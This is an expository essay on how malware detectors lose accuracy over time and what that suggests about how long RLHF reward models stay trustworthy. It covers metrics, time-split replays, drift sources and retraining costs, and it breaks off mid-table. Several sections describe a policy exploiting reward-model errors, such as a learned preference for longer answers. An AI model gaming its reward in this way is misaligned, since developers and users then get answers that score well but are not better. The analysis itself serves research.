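# How fast detectors decay against adaptive adversaries, and what that implies for how long reward models last

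## Detectors, reward models and what it means for them to decay

A malware detector is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to mark new files as harmful or harmless. Its performance falls with age because malware and ordinary software both keep changing. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps dated between 2013 and 2025 and trained four detectors on only the apps from 2013 and 2014. The best detector, an ensemble of decision trees, missed 1.7% of the malware from those two years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 onwards. The two later figures are averages over years that differed a great deal.

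A reward model is a related kind of classifier. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its score can stand in for human judgement, and then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training shifts the policy's answers toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's inputs change as training proceeds. A detector trained last year misses much of this year's malware, which raises the question of how long developers can trust a reward model while they train a policy against it.

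### Training and scoring a detector

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Drebin, a well-known Android detector with a typical design. Software unpacks an app without running it and lists its features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The app is then represented as a row of zeros and ones showing which of all the possible features it has, more than two million in their data. A linear support vector machine, one of the simpler learning methods, gives each feature a weight. The detector raises an alarm if the weights of the app's features add up to more than a threshold.

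The labels come from other detectors. VirusTotal, an online service, runs each file through many antivirus products. Kan and colleagues count an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They drop the apps in between, about 9% of the collection they drew on, which probably removes some of the hardest cases.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps and 100 of them are malware, roughly the share that Kan and colleagues judged realistic for Android.

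| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless (900) | 15 | 885 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 60 of 75, or 0.80. Recall is the share of malware caught, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), or about 0.69. Accuracy would be 94.5%, which makes the detector look better than it is, because one that never raised an alarm would still reach 90%. This is why most of the malware literature reports F1.

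F1 also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the share of malware in the test set. If half the test set is malware, the same detector's precision rises to 0.97 and its F1 to 0.74, even though its detection and false-positive rates haven't changed. Published F1 scores go as high as 0.99, and Kan and colleagues argue that unrealistic mixtures like this inflate many of them, as does training data that postdates the test data.

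A detector can also decay by one measure while barely changing by another. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of a detector trained on three months of Windows files, with the threshold fixed so that 0.1% of harmless files would set off an alarm. Over the following months, the detector still ranked files in nearly the right order, and the chance that a random malicious file outscored a random harmless one never fell below 0.9986. But the threshold no longer kept false alarms near 0.1%, and the rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

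### Training a reward model, and training against it

Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer.

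To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A reward model therefore has no natural threshold between good and bad answers, and doesn't have precision or recall as a detector does. The nearest equivalent is the share of answer pairs it wasn't trained on that it ranks in the same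 order as people do.

Developers then freeze the reward model, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe, and start a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The next batch comes from the altered policy. With π for the policy in training, π₀ for the policy it started as and τ for a constant that the developers choose, the aim is to maximize

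average r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt and y an answer. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over answers that the trained policy writes, of the natural logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), and its unit is the nat. If the trained policy's typical answers are about 22,000 times as probable as they were at the start, the divergence is about 10 nats.

Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some exploitation remains even with the penalty. The policy that maximizes the expression above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales. If two answers are equally good but one is overrated by half a point, then with τ at 0.1 the overrated answer's probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150. A larger τ shrinks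 that factor, but it shrinks the gain for better answers in the same way, because the formula treats an error in the score the same as a real difference in quality.

The South African example suggests where such errors come from. The preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from a single comparison which of these properties made it preferred. Sun and van der Schaar note that people tend to prefer lengthy answers and that reward models learn this bias. A policy can then score higher by writing more.

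### Drift and its sources

Drift is change over time in a classifier's inputs or in how those inputs relate to labels. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) distinguishes virtual, real and hybrid drift. In virtual drift, the mixture of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. In real drift, the correct label changes, as when "Jacob Zuma" stopped being the right answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" in 2018. Hybrid drift combines the two. Drift also varies in pace. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring forms, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) calls the abrupt kind the easiest to detect.

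Within one training run, a reward model faces mostly virtual drift, because the policy's answers change over a few days while people's opinion of a given answer hardly does. Developers fit the reward model to answers from an early policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the model cannot represent human judgement exactly, the best fit to those early answers is generally not the best fit to later ones, and even unlimited comparisons of early answers would not close the gap. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) likewise attributes unreliable rewards to a policy that changes while the reward model stays fixed. The drift is also incremental, since the usual algorithms limit the size of each update, and nobody has human labels for the new answers unless the developers stop to collect them. Malware analysts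 have the same problem, since they also lack the fresh labels that would reveal the decay.

What moves the inputs matters at least as much as how they move, and here three sources need keeping apart.

Some drift happens without anyone trying to evade a detector. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, compared each year's Android apps with those of 2013 and found that the harmless apps had drifted further than the malware, most of all in the structure of their function calls. They put this down to new system interfaces, frameworks and development habits.

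Other change comes from opponents who adapt to classifiers in general. Malware authors test their work before they release it. AVCheck let them check a file against many commercial antivirus products until police in several countries took it offline in May 2025, according to CyberScoop (2025). INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports in its notice *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* that Dutch police described it as one of the most widely used services of its kind. Mariano Graziano and colleagues searched six years of submissions to Anubis, a public system that runs suspicious files in isolation, and found authors testing malware still in development. An author who keeps editing a file until the commercial products stop flagging it may well also evade a detector they never tested against, if it relies on similar features.

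The remaining source is an opponent who optimizes against one particular classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe an attacker who probes the deployed classifier, learns from its responses where the boundary lies and builds inputs to cross it. They identify three characteristics of this drift: it changes only the malicious inputs, the attacker always aims to subvert the deployed classifier, and the drift depends on which classifier that is, so its direction changes when the defender replaces the classifier.

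Malware authors mostly adapt to detectors in general, though some attack a specific product. Nobody wrote malware in 2018 to defeat a detector that Haque and colleagues trained years later, so their 64.1% miss rate reflects only untargeted change and general adaptation, which are hard to tell apart. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a Windows detector on one month of data, and its miss rate on malware families it had trained on rose from 3.6% to 15.3% in under a year. Some malware authors may have rewritten their code to evade antivirus products, but Saul and colleagues point out that a routine update can alter the same features by accident.

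A policy in training belongs with the optimizers. It can exploit the scorer's errors without any intent to deceive, because the learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. It also has better access to the scorer than almost any malware author has to a detector. A scanning service shows an author which products flagged a file, while the policy's training algorithm gets a score for every answer, precise enough to register a slight improvement, from the same model whose errors it is exploiting. For example, a run with 512 answers at each of 1,000 updates collects about half a million scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats distribution shift and the exploitation of reward errors as central concerns of RLHF because the policy samples from its current self and updates on a learned reward.

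The drift only partly fits Sethi and Kantardzic's marks, though. It does depend on the deployed scorer, but there is no separate malicious class, since all of the policy's answers move together, and the movement need not subvert anything. Malware that slips past a detector is always a loss for the defender, whereas a policy that gains a point of reward may have written a better answer. Early in a run it often has, or RLHF would be useless. Developers also control both the policy and the scorer. They can retrain the scorer, as a security company retrains its detector, but they can also stop the run or strengthen the penalty, and a security company has no such control over a malware author.

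### Two scales

The two fields therefore plot decay against different things. Security researchers use calendar time. In an often-cited case, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on a year of apps and saw its F1 fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Researchers often compare such declines using AUT, the average height of the performance curve over a stated period. Calendar time is a proxy for whatever changed during it, and some months bring more change than others. One of the detectors that Kamol and colleagues trained on 2013 data averaged a higher F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 (0.48) than on apps from 2016 and 2017 (0.40), with large swings between years.

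Wall-clock time is nearly irrelevant to an optimizer, since doubling the hardware can roughly halve the time a run takes. Researchers who attack detectors count queries, which measure how much information the attacker has obtained from the target. Those who study reward models count training steps or, more often, nats of KL divergence, and plot the reward model's score beside that of a more trusted judge to see where the two scores diverge. Step counts are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on batch size and learning rate. KL divergence is easier to compare, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. A harmless change of style and a trick that fools the scorer can both move the policy by the same number of nats.

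There is no way to convert months of detector aging into nats of optimization against a reward model, and there may never be one. The rest of the argument depends on whether results on one scale are still evidence about the other. They could be if both kinds of decay happen because inputs leave the region that the training data covered. In that case, findings about which features age slowly, or how much performance a few fresh labels recover, might hold for reward models too. If optimization does its damage mainly by searching for the reward model's errors, tests that replay old malware are weak evidence about reward models, and deliberate attacks on detectors are the closer comparison.

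## Time-split replays: how fast malware detectors lose accuracy

Most of what researchers know about detector aging comes from replays. In a replay, they train a detector on the oldest files in a dated archive, then test it on the rest in order, month by month, as though it had been deployed and never updated. This takes little work because the files and labels already exist, and anyone with the archive can repeat it. Replays are also easy to get wrong. Kan and colleagues rebuilt DREBIN, a linear Android malware detector, and showed that it can score an F1 of 0.98 or 0.47 on apps from the same archive, depending on how the experimenter arranges them.

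### Three constraints on a fair replay

In a time-split replay, every app in the training set has to predate every app in the test set. Much malware research has instead used cross-validation, which shuffles the data, splits it into, say, ten parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of programs that share code, and a shuffled split puts members of nearly every family into the training set. The detector is then tested mostly on close relatives of malware it has trained on, whereas in deployment it also meets new families it has not trained on.

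The harmless and malicious apps in each test period also have to come from the same dates. Researchers often collect them from different sources, and if the malware is older, a detector can learn which Android functions are recent rather than which apps are dangerous.

The remaining constraint is that the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Kan and colleagues use 10% for Android, a compromise between estimates that range from about 6% to 16.3%. The lower estimate comes from an industry source, and the higher is the share of malware in AndroZoo, the University of Luxembourg's archive of more than 22 million apps.

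They measured how each mistake in dating affects DREBIN's F1, keeping malware at 10% of both the training and test sets. The left-hand figures below come from the smaller 2019 study that Kan and colleagues later extended.

| Arrangement of the data | Apps from 2014–2016 | Apps from 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-part cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Test set includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.64 |
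| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| All constraints met | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Cross-validation inflated the score in both datasets, by more than any other mistake. Mismatched periods had a less predictable effect. They raised F1 in the three-year data and lowered it in the five-year data, probably because a shortcut based on dates helps only when it also holds for the test apps. Mismatched periods can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, so a low score doesn't prove that the experiment was careful.

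Too much malware in the test set also inflates F1. With 90% malware in both the training and the test set, DREBIN's F1 on correctly dated apps is 0.80 rather than 0.47. That is a weak result, because a program that flagged every app as malware would score 0.95 on the same test. On a test set with 10% malware, that program would score only 0.18, which is a useful baseline for the figures below.

### Area under time

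Once a replay has produced one F1 per month, AUT condenses the curve into a single number. If F1(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

AUT(F1, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)] / 2.

Suppose a detector scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, and the AUT is the mean of these three numbers, 0.62. This is slightly above the plain average of 0.60 because the first and last months count half as much as the others.

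A detector that scored a steady 0.62 every month would have the same AUT without decaying. AUT combines how well a detector performed at first with how quickly it got worse, so two AUTs alone can't show which detector ages faster. AUT also depends on the length of the test, so an AUT over ten weeks is a poor guide to one over four years.

### Four years of DREBIN

The extended study used 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, 26,387 of them malware. Kan and colleagues trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 to 2018. Besides DREBIN, they ran DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. In cross-validation, DREBIN reached an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin reached 0.84. Over the 48-month replay, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49.

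Those averages conceal a good deal of movement. Here is DREBIN's AUT for each quarter:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2016 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2018 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The F1 score barely changed for nine months, then fell by a third in two quarters. It recovered a little during 2016, fell again to 0.31 at the start of 2017, and climbed unevenly to 0.55 before dropping to 0.14 in the last quarter of 2018. That is below the floor of 0.18, the score of a program that flags everything, although such a program would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

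A half-life describes this curve poorly, because DREBIN didn't lose the same fraction of its remaining accuracy in every period. Its score first dropped below half its starting value in early 2017, about two years after the first test quarter. A two-year half-life predicts scores of 0.63 for the third quarter of 2015 and 0.22 for the third quarter of 2018, but the measured scores were 0.74 and 0.55. The score also rose back above the halfway mark in mid-2017 and stayed there for fifteen months. An operator who extrapolated from DREBIN's scores through September 2015 would have expected it to last for years.

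Most of the loss was in recall. Over the four years, DREBIN missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its AUT was 0.75 for precision but only 0.39 for recall. Precision held steady through 2016 and then declined too.

The detector may have missed malware because it was too cautious about raising alarms. Kan and colleagues tested a similar explanation by changing the share of malware in the training set, which shifts the boundary between alarm and no alarm. They chose the share using only data from 2014, and for DREBIN it was 55%. The retuned detector missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, and its AUT for F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.51. DeepDrebin's rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Moving the boundary helped, but most of the decay remained.

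A more sophisticated learning method didn't prevent the decay either. In the 2019 study, which tested detectors only through 2016, the neural network, DeepDrebin, had looked more durable than the other detectors. In the longer replay, it again did better in 2016 (an AUT of 0.55, against DREBIN's 0.51) but worse in 2017 and 2018, and Kan and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) compared nine learning algorithms and found no strong link between the choice of algorithm and the effect of drift, although it ran them only at their default settings. In the same study, large language models prompted with a few labelled examples showed promise as detectors, but drift still affected them to some extent.

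### Two families behind most of the drop

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) traced the stepwise fall in DREBIN's score over the same five years of data to particular kinds of malware. They trained a linear detector on the first six months of 2014. For each later month, they trained a second detector on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and tested both detectors on the other half. Where the second detector did much better, the month contained something that the early data hadn't covered. They limited the analysis to the five largest of 177 malware families to keep it manageable, after checking that the detector decayed in much the same way on the smaller dataset.

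The gap between the two detectors widened most sharply in July 2016, January 2017 and October 2018. Two of those dates match the drop to 0.31 and the final drop to 0.14 in the quarterly figures above. In all three months, most of the malware that only the better-informed detector caught came from two families, Airpush and Dnotua.

The two families caused trouble for different reasons. Dnotua was a new family, absent from the first six months of the archive and common only from the start of 2017. It then hardly changed, and a detector trained on its first six months of samples caught 98.7% of later ones. Adding early Dnotua samples to the original training set markedly improved the decay curve, though some drops remained. Airpush had been in the training data from the start, but it evolved, and a detector trained only on early Airpush caught just 51% of later samples. A third family, Revmob,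 caused neither problem. A detector trained on six months of Revmob samples caught every later one in the archive, apparently because the family kept contacting the same web addresses.

Giving the second detector that month's harmless apps as well as that month's malware made almost no difference to its score. This is compatible with the finding of Kamol and colleagues that harmless Android apps drifted further than malware did. Inputs can move a long way without crossing a detector's decision boundary, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to the amount of decay.

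If two families can produce most of a four-year decline, the decline reflects a few events rather than a steady rate of decay. A different archive would contain different events at different times. At least one of these events may also be an artifact of sampling. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the archive's builders sampled the apps from 2014 to 2016 in mid-2017 and those from 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. The two samples meet at New Year 2017, exactly when Dnotua becomes common and DREBIN's score drops to 0.31. Dnotua may well have spread then, but the decay curve alone can't distinguish that from a change in sampling, which would produce the same drop.

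### Windows programs and PDF files

Detectors for other file types have held up better. Kan and colleagues replayed EMBER, a public collection of about 404,000 Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the first three months and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. They also replayed Hidost, a collection of about 1.6 million PDF files from the summer and autumn of 2012, training on four weeks and testing on ten. The AUT was 0.97, with small dips in the third and fifth weeks.

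They suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable. Malicious PDFs also tend to carry their attack in embedded scripts, which may make them easier to recognize even when other features change. These explanations are reasonable, but the figures support them less than they appear to. More than a third of the EMBER files are malware, which raises F1 even for a detector with no skill. A file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, so the test left out most of the doubtful cases. Much of the decline began in January 2018, when the makers of EMBER deliberately started to include malware that was harder to detect. The PDF test's ten weeks may be too short to show any aging, since DREBIN looked stable for its first nine months.

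*Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) provides better evidence that some malware changes slowly. The study covered more than 3,500 Windows samples from three families over five years. Malware writers usually pack their programs, wrapping them in a layer of compression or encryption that makes each copy look different from the outside. Singh and colleagues used samples without this layer and recorded which pairs of machine instructions appeared in sequence. By that measure the families barely drifted, and a retrained classifier was hardly more accurate than the original. They caution that three families can't represent malware in general. Still, the result suggests that the speed of decay depends heavily on what a detector measures, since the harmful code stayed nearly the same while the outer layer changed constantly.

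### Newer Android figures, and how the dataset moves them

The most recent replay shows the steepest decline. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) mainly study attacks on detectors, but they also report how well seven Android malware detectors performed over time with no attack and no retraining. They trained each detector once on apps from 2021 and once on apps from 2022, then averaged the results. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

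| Detector | First month | Three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) | 83.3 | 23.5 |
| HCC (a neural network that also learns malware families) | 82.3 | 28.6 |
| Linear SVM (DREBIN's method) | 81.7 | 25.8 |
| RAMDA (a neural network designed to resist evasion) | 80.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 24.7 |
| SecSVM (a linear detector designed to resist evasion) | 78.7 | 24.7 |
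| DRMD (trained by reinforcement learning) | 76.8 | 36.0 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 26.7 |

The actual average of 26.7% means that much of the loss came early, since a score that fell in a straight line from 80.4% to zero over three years would average about 40%. The random forest was the best detector in its first month but had the lowest average over three years, while DRMD went from last place to first by a wide margin. Seven detectors are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that a detector with a good score at launch can still decay quickly. RAMDA and SecSVM, which were designed to resist evasion, declined as badly as the rest.

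The datasets differ too much for this comparison to show that Android malware now changes faster than it did in 2015, when DREBIN kept a score near 0.74 for nine months. McFadden and colleagues used Hypercube, which Chow and colleagues designed after finding that two older datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, produced different results for the same detectors. Both older datasets satisfy all three constraints above, and DREBIN's four-year decline was measured on Transcendent. When trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015, DREBIN has an AUT of 0.85 on APIGraph and 0.71 on Transcendent.

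Chow and colleagues traced such discrepancies to several choices that researchers rarely discuss, including how many antivirus products must flag an app before it counts as malware. APIGraph requires 15 and Transcendent four. When they rebuilt APIGraph with lower thresholds, the AUT of HCC over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.79 with a threshold of four and to 0.68 with a threshold of two. Malware that 15 products flag is presumably easier to detect, so a test limited to it hides part of the decay. Hypercube uses a threshold of two. When McFadden and colleagues tried a threshold of four, the misclassification rate for malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%.

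Which app store the apps come from matters even more. In an experiment without any time split, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. It had an F1 of 0.90 on a test set built the same way. When they swapped the stores in the test set, its F1 fell to 0.08, so the detector had largely learned to recognize where an app came from. Hypercube takes both kinds of app from Google Play alone. If an archive's sources shift over the years, errors caused by the change in stores would look like decay in a replay.

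Even the dates assigned to apps are uncertain. Kan and colleagues relied on the date stamp in an app's code file, which always matched VirusTotal's records in their check of 25,000 apps. Chow and colleagues consider the stamp unreliable, since an app's author can change it and Android's development tools stopped recording it by default after 2016. They also found that old malware resurfaces. In 2025 they drew new samples by Transcendent's rules and compared them with samples from a reconstruction of the archive as it stood in 2019. In the newer samples, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 came from families already in the training data. How much malware seems to have changed in a given year therefore depends partly on when researchers collect the samples.

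A detector's score also depends on which year it was trained on. On Transcendent, DREBIN's AUT for the year after training was 0.71 when trained on 2014, 0.75 on 2015, 0.63 on 2016 and 0.80 on 2017. MalScan, which uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions, scored far below DREBIN in the first three of those tests and slightly above it in the fourth. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck, and recommend that researchers train on several different years and report the mean and spread of the resulting AUTs. They surveyed 42 Android datasets and found that researchers had tested only seven on more than one split.

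These effects are about as large as the differences that replays are supposed to measure. Every Android detector in these long replays got much worse without new training data, so the direction of the result is secure, but the speed of the decline is uncertain. An AUT of 0.50 over four years and an average of 0.27 over three years reflect the particular collections as much as the malware, and neither supports a forecast such as "a detector lasts nine months".

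### What a replay leaves out

A decay curve combines untargeted change with adaptation to detectors in general. Singh and colleagues divide the untargeted change into natural evolution, in which authors add features and fix bugs, and environmental evolution, in which new compilers and libraries alter a program whose author has changed nothing. McFadden and colleagues regard drift in malware as at least partly linked to evasion, because malware authors develop their programs and try to evade detection at the same time. In the two-family analysis, for example, a detector became less able to recognize Airpush as the features that identified it changed. Airpush's authors may have changed those features to avoid detection or because they switched to a different advertising service.

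Labels bias the results in the other direction because they come from antivirus products. The labels take about a year to settle, which gives the products time to catch up, but malware that they all permanently miss enters the test set as a harmless app. If a detector also misses it, the replay counts that as a correct answer. Replays therefore undercount the most successful evasions, and the true decay may be somewhat worse than the curves show.

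A more serious limitation of replays is that nobody wrote the archived malware to defeat the detector being tested. If DREBIN had been protecting millions of phones in 2015, malware writers would have had a reason to study it, and its nine-month plateau might have been much shorter. Kan and colleagues describe deliberate attacks as an artificially induced worst case of drift, whereas a replay measures a milder form.

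This limits what we can learn about reward models from replays, but one finding may carry over. DREBIN's worst quarters came when kinds of malware it handled badly became common, and until then it had seemed to work well. If a type of answer that the reward model overrates becomes common through training, the model's accuracy earlier in the run would give no warning.

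## Retraining schedules: what they recover and what they cost

The replays above leave a detector unchanged for years, but operators can retrain one that is in use. Retraining takes computing time, but labels are scarcer, because someone has to determine which new files are malicious. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand. Most of the experiments below measure how much lost performance a given number of labels restores.

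### From no updates to full retraining

Kan and colleagues repeated their 48-month replay of DREBIN and DeepDrebin with an update after every month. In the version that required the most labelling, they added all of that month's apps to the training set with their correct labels. In the versions that required less, they used active learning, which means labelling only the small share of new items that should help the detector most. They picked the apps the detector was least certain about, since these lie closest to its boundary between harmless and malicious.

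| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, DeepDrebin | DREBIN's gain per 1,000 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 | – |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.0007 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 | 0.793 | 0.002 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.0002 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. The first 1,993 labels raised DREBIN's AUT by 0.136, or about 0.07 per thousand, and recovered nearly half of what full retraining recovers. The last 151,135 labels raised it by 0.031, or about 0.0002 per thousand, so the average gain per label was more than 300 times larger in the first batch than in the last. The gain per label fell unevenly in between. Going from 5% to 10% barely changed DREBIN's AUT but raised DeepDrebin's by 0.040, so small differences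 between neighbouring rows are weak evidence.

At 80 labels a day, the 1% schedule takes about half a day's work each month. Labelling everything would take nearly seven years of work for four years of apps, and the archive is only a sample of the market. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day, and 80 is 0.8% of that. A real company is therefore close to the 1% row if the share of apps labelled matters. It is much better off if the absolute number matters, because 80 a day is far more than the 42 a month that produced DREBIN's first large gain. We can't tell which matters from this experiment, because the size of the archive never varied.

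The value of extra labels also depended on how long the test ran. Over the first two years, DREBIN scored 0.808 whether Kan and colleagues labelled 10% of the apps or all of them, so the advantage of full labelling appeared only later. DeepDrebin needed more labels in those two years. The 1% schedule raised its AUT only from 0.636 to 0.660, while full retraining raised it to 0.812.

Even with full monthly retraining, both detectors scored below their cross-validated results of 0.85 for DREBIN and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. A detector trained on everything up to the end of March still hasn't been trained on the new malware that appears in April. Part of the gap may instead come from the amount of training data, because cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of all five years, while monthly retraining starts with a single year.

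More old data is no substitute for recent labels. *LAMD* (2025) reports that enlarging the training set with apps from the same period improved detection of similar apps but not of apps that had drifted far, and suggests that the extra data may reinforce outdated patterns. Choosing new features seems to add little to retraining. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues retrained an Android detector every month from 2015 to 2021 on the latest three months of labelled apps. They kept the same 20,000 features from early 2015 in one version and chose new ones every month in the other. The two versions performed almost identically, and F1 stayed high throughout, although the number of distinct features in the archive grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end, only about 2,100 of the original features still occurred in any recent app, but these were enough once retraining had updated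 their weights.

### Choosing what to label

The gain from a small budget depends on the selection rule, and picking the least certain items is not always a good rule. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight rules on Android apps, updated quarterly, and on the EMBER collection of Windows programs, updated monthly. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of harmless files would trigger an alarm. These are some of the average F1 scores, in percent, for a random forest:

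| Labels and selection rule | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| 1%, at random | 78.0 | 76.7 |
| 1%, least certain | 78.4 | 68.3 |
| 1%, BADGE | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| 10%, at random | 81.4 | 86.5 |
| 10%, least certain | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| 10%, BADGE | 84.4 | 90.3 |
| All labelled | 86.1 | 91.4 |

BADGE is a rule that selects items that are uncertain and different from one another. When 1% of the Windows files were labelled, choosing the files the detector was least certain about recovered much less than choosing at random. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a small batch can be unrepresentative, with too many outliers or too many files from one class, and that a detector retrained on it may end up worse than before. On the Android data, a linear detector scored 78.5 after retraining on a random 1%, compared with 80.0 without retraining. The Windows results are probably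 more reliable, because the stated dates of the Android training apps overlap with the test period, though the overlap may be a misprint.

With 10% of files labelled, most rules performed nearly as well as full labelling, which is the basis for the claim that operators can cut annotation by up to 90%. That saving is relative to labelling every file, which nobody does by hand. EMBER has about 62,500 labelled files a month, so a tenth of them is still about 200 a day, well over the 80 that Miller and colleagues thought a company could manage.

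### Retraining when an alarm fires

Another way to save effort is to retrain only when the data appear to have changed. Some drift alarms track the detector's error rate, which requires correct labels for recent files. Others track only the inputs, so they need no labels, but they may go off for changes that don't affect the detector's decisions, such as the large drift in harmless Android apps.

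*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tests label-free alarms on 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted by date within each family and cut into batches of 50. The best alarm fits a boundary around the typical apps in one batch and counts how many apps in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of outliers to typical apps changes by more than a set amount, the alarm fires and the classifier trains on the new batch. A neural network that trained only once had an average accuracy of 0.825. Retraining on every batch raised this to 0.967, and retraining only after alarms raised it to 0.949 with about 65% fewer retrainings. An earlier study, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025), used an alarm based on clustering and also found accuracy comparable to periodic retraining.

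This is weaker evidence for alarms than it looks. The classifiers distinguished between malware families rather than between malware and harmless apps. The experimenters tuned every classifier on the test data and chose the alarm's settings after seeing how each setting traded accuracy against retraining. They describe the tuned results as an upper bound. The comparison also lacks a fixed schedule that retrains on every third batch, which would save about as much work without an alarm and might have done nearly as well.

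### Training on the detector's own guesses

Pseudo-labels need no human work. The detector classifies the new files, and its most confident predictions enter the training set as if they were correct. This can work when drift is gradual, because last month's detector still classifies most of this month's files correctly, and retraining can shift its boundary in small steps. But confident mistakes also enter the training set and make the next version more confident in them, a problem researchers call self-poisoning.

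Minnei and colleagues tested 24 combinations of two simple pseudo-labelling rules, several detectors and several budgets, and all did worse than never retraining. On the Windows files, F1 fell from 66.3 to between 54.6 and 60.9.

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) did better with a more careful design, which sets a different confidence threshold for each class. On one of its Android datasets, the detector had to be at least 96% confident before a file entered the training set as harmless, but only 63% to 70% confident for malware, depending on the model. Malware drifts more in the paper's data, so detectors are rarely confident about the new kinds, and a high threshold would exclude the examples most worth learning from. The thresholds move each month with the detector's average confidence. ADAPT also trains on altered copies and blends of existing samples, partly to keep the detector's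 confidence closer to its accuracy. The table gives F1 in percent for the model that did best with ADAPT on each dataset.

| Test data | Model | Never updated | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | XGBoost (decision trees) | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
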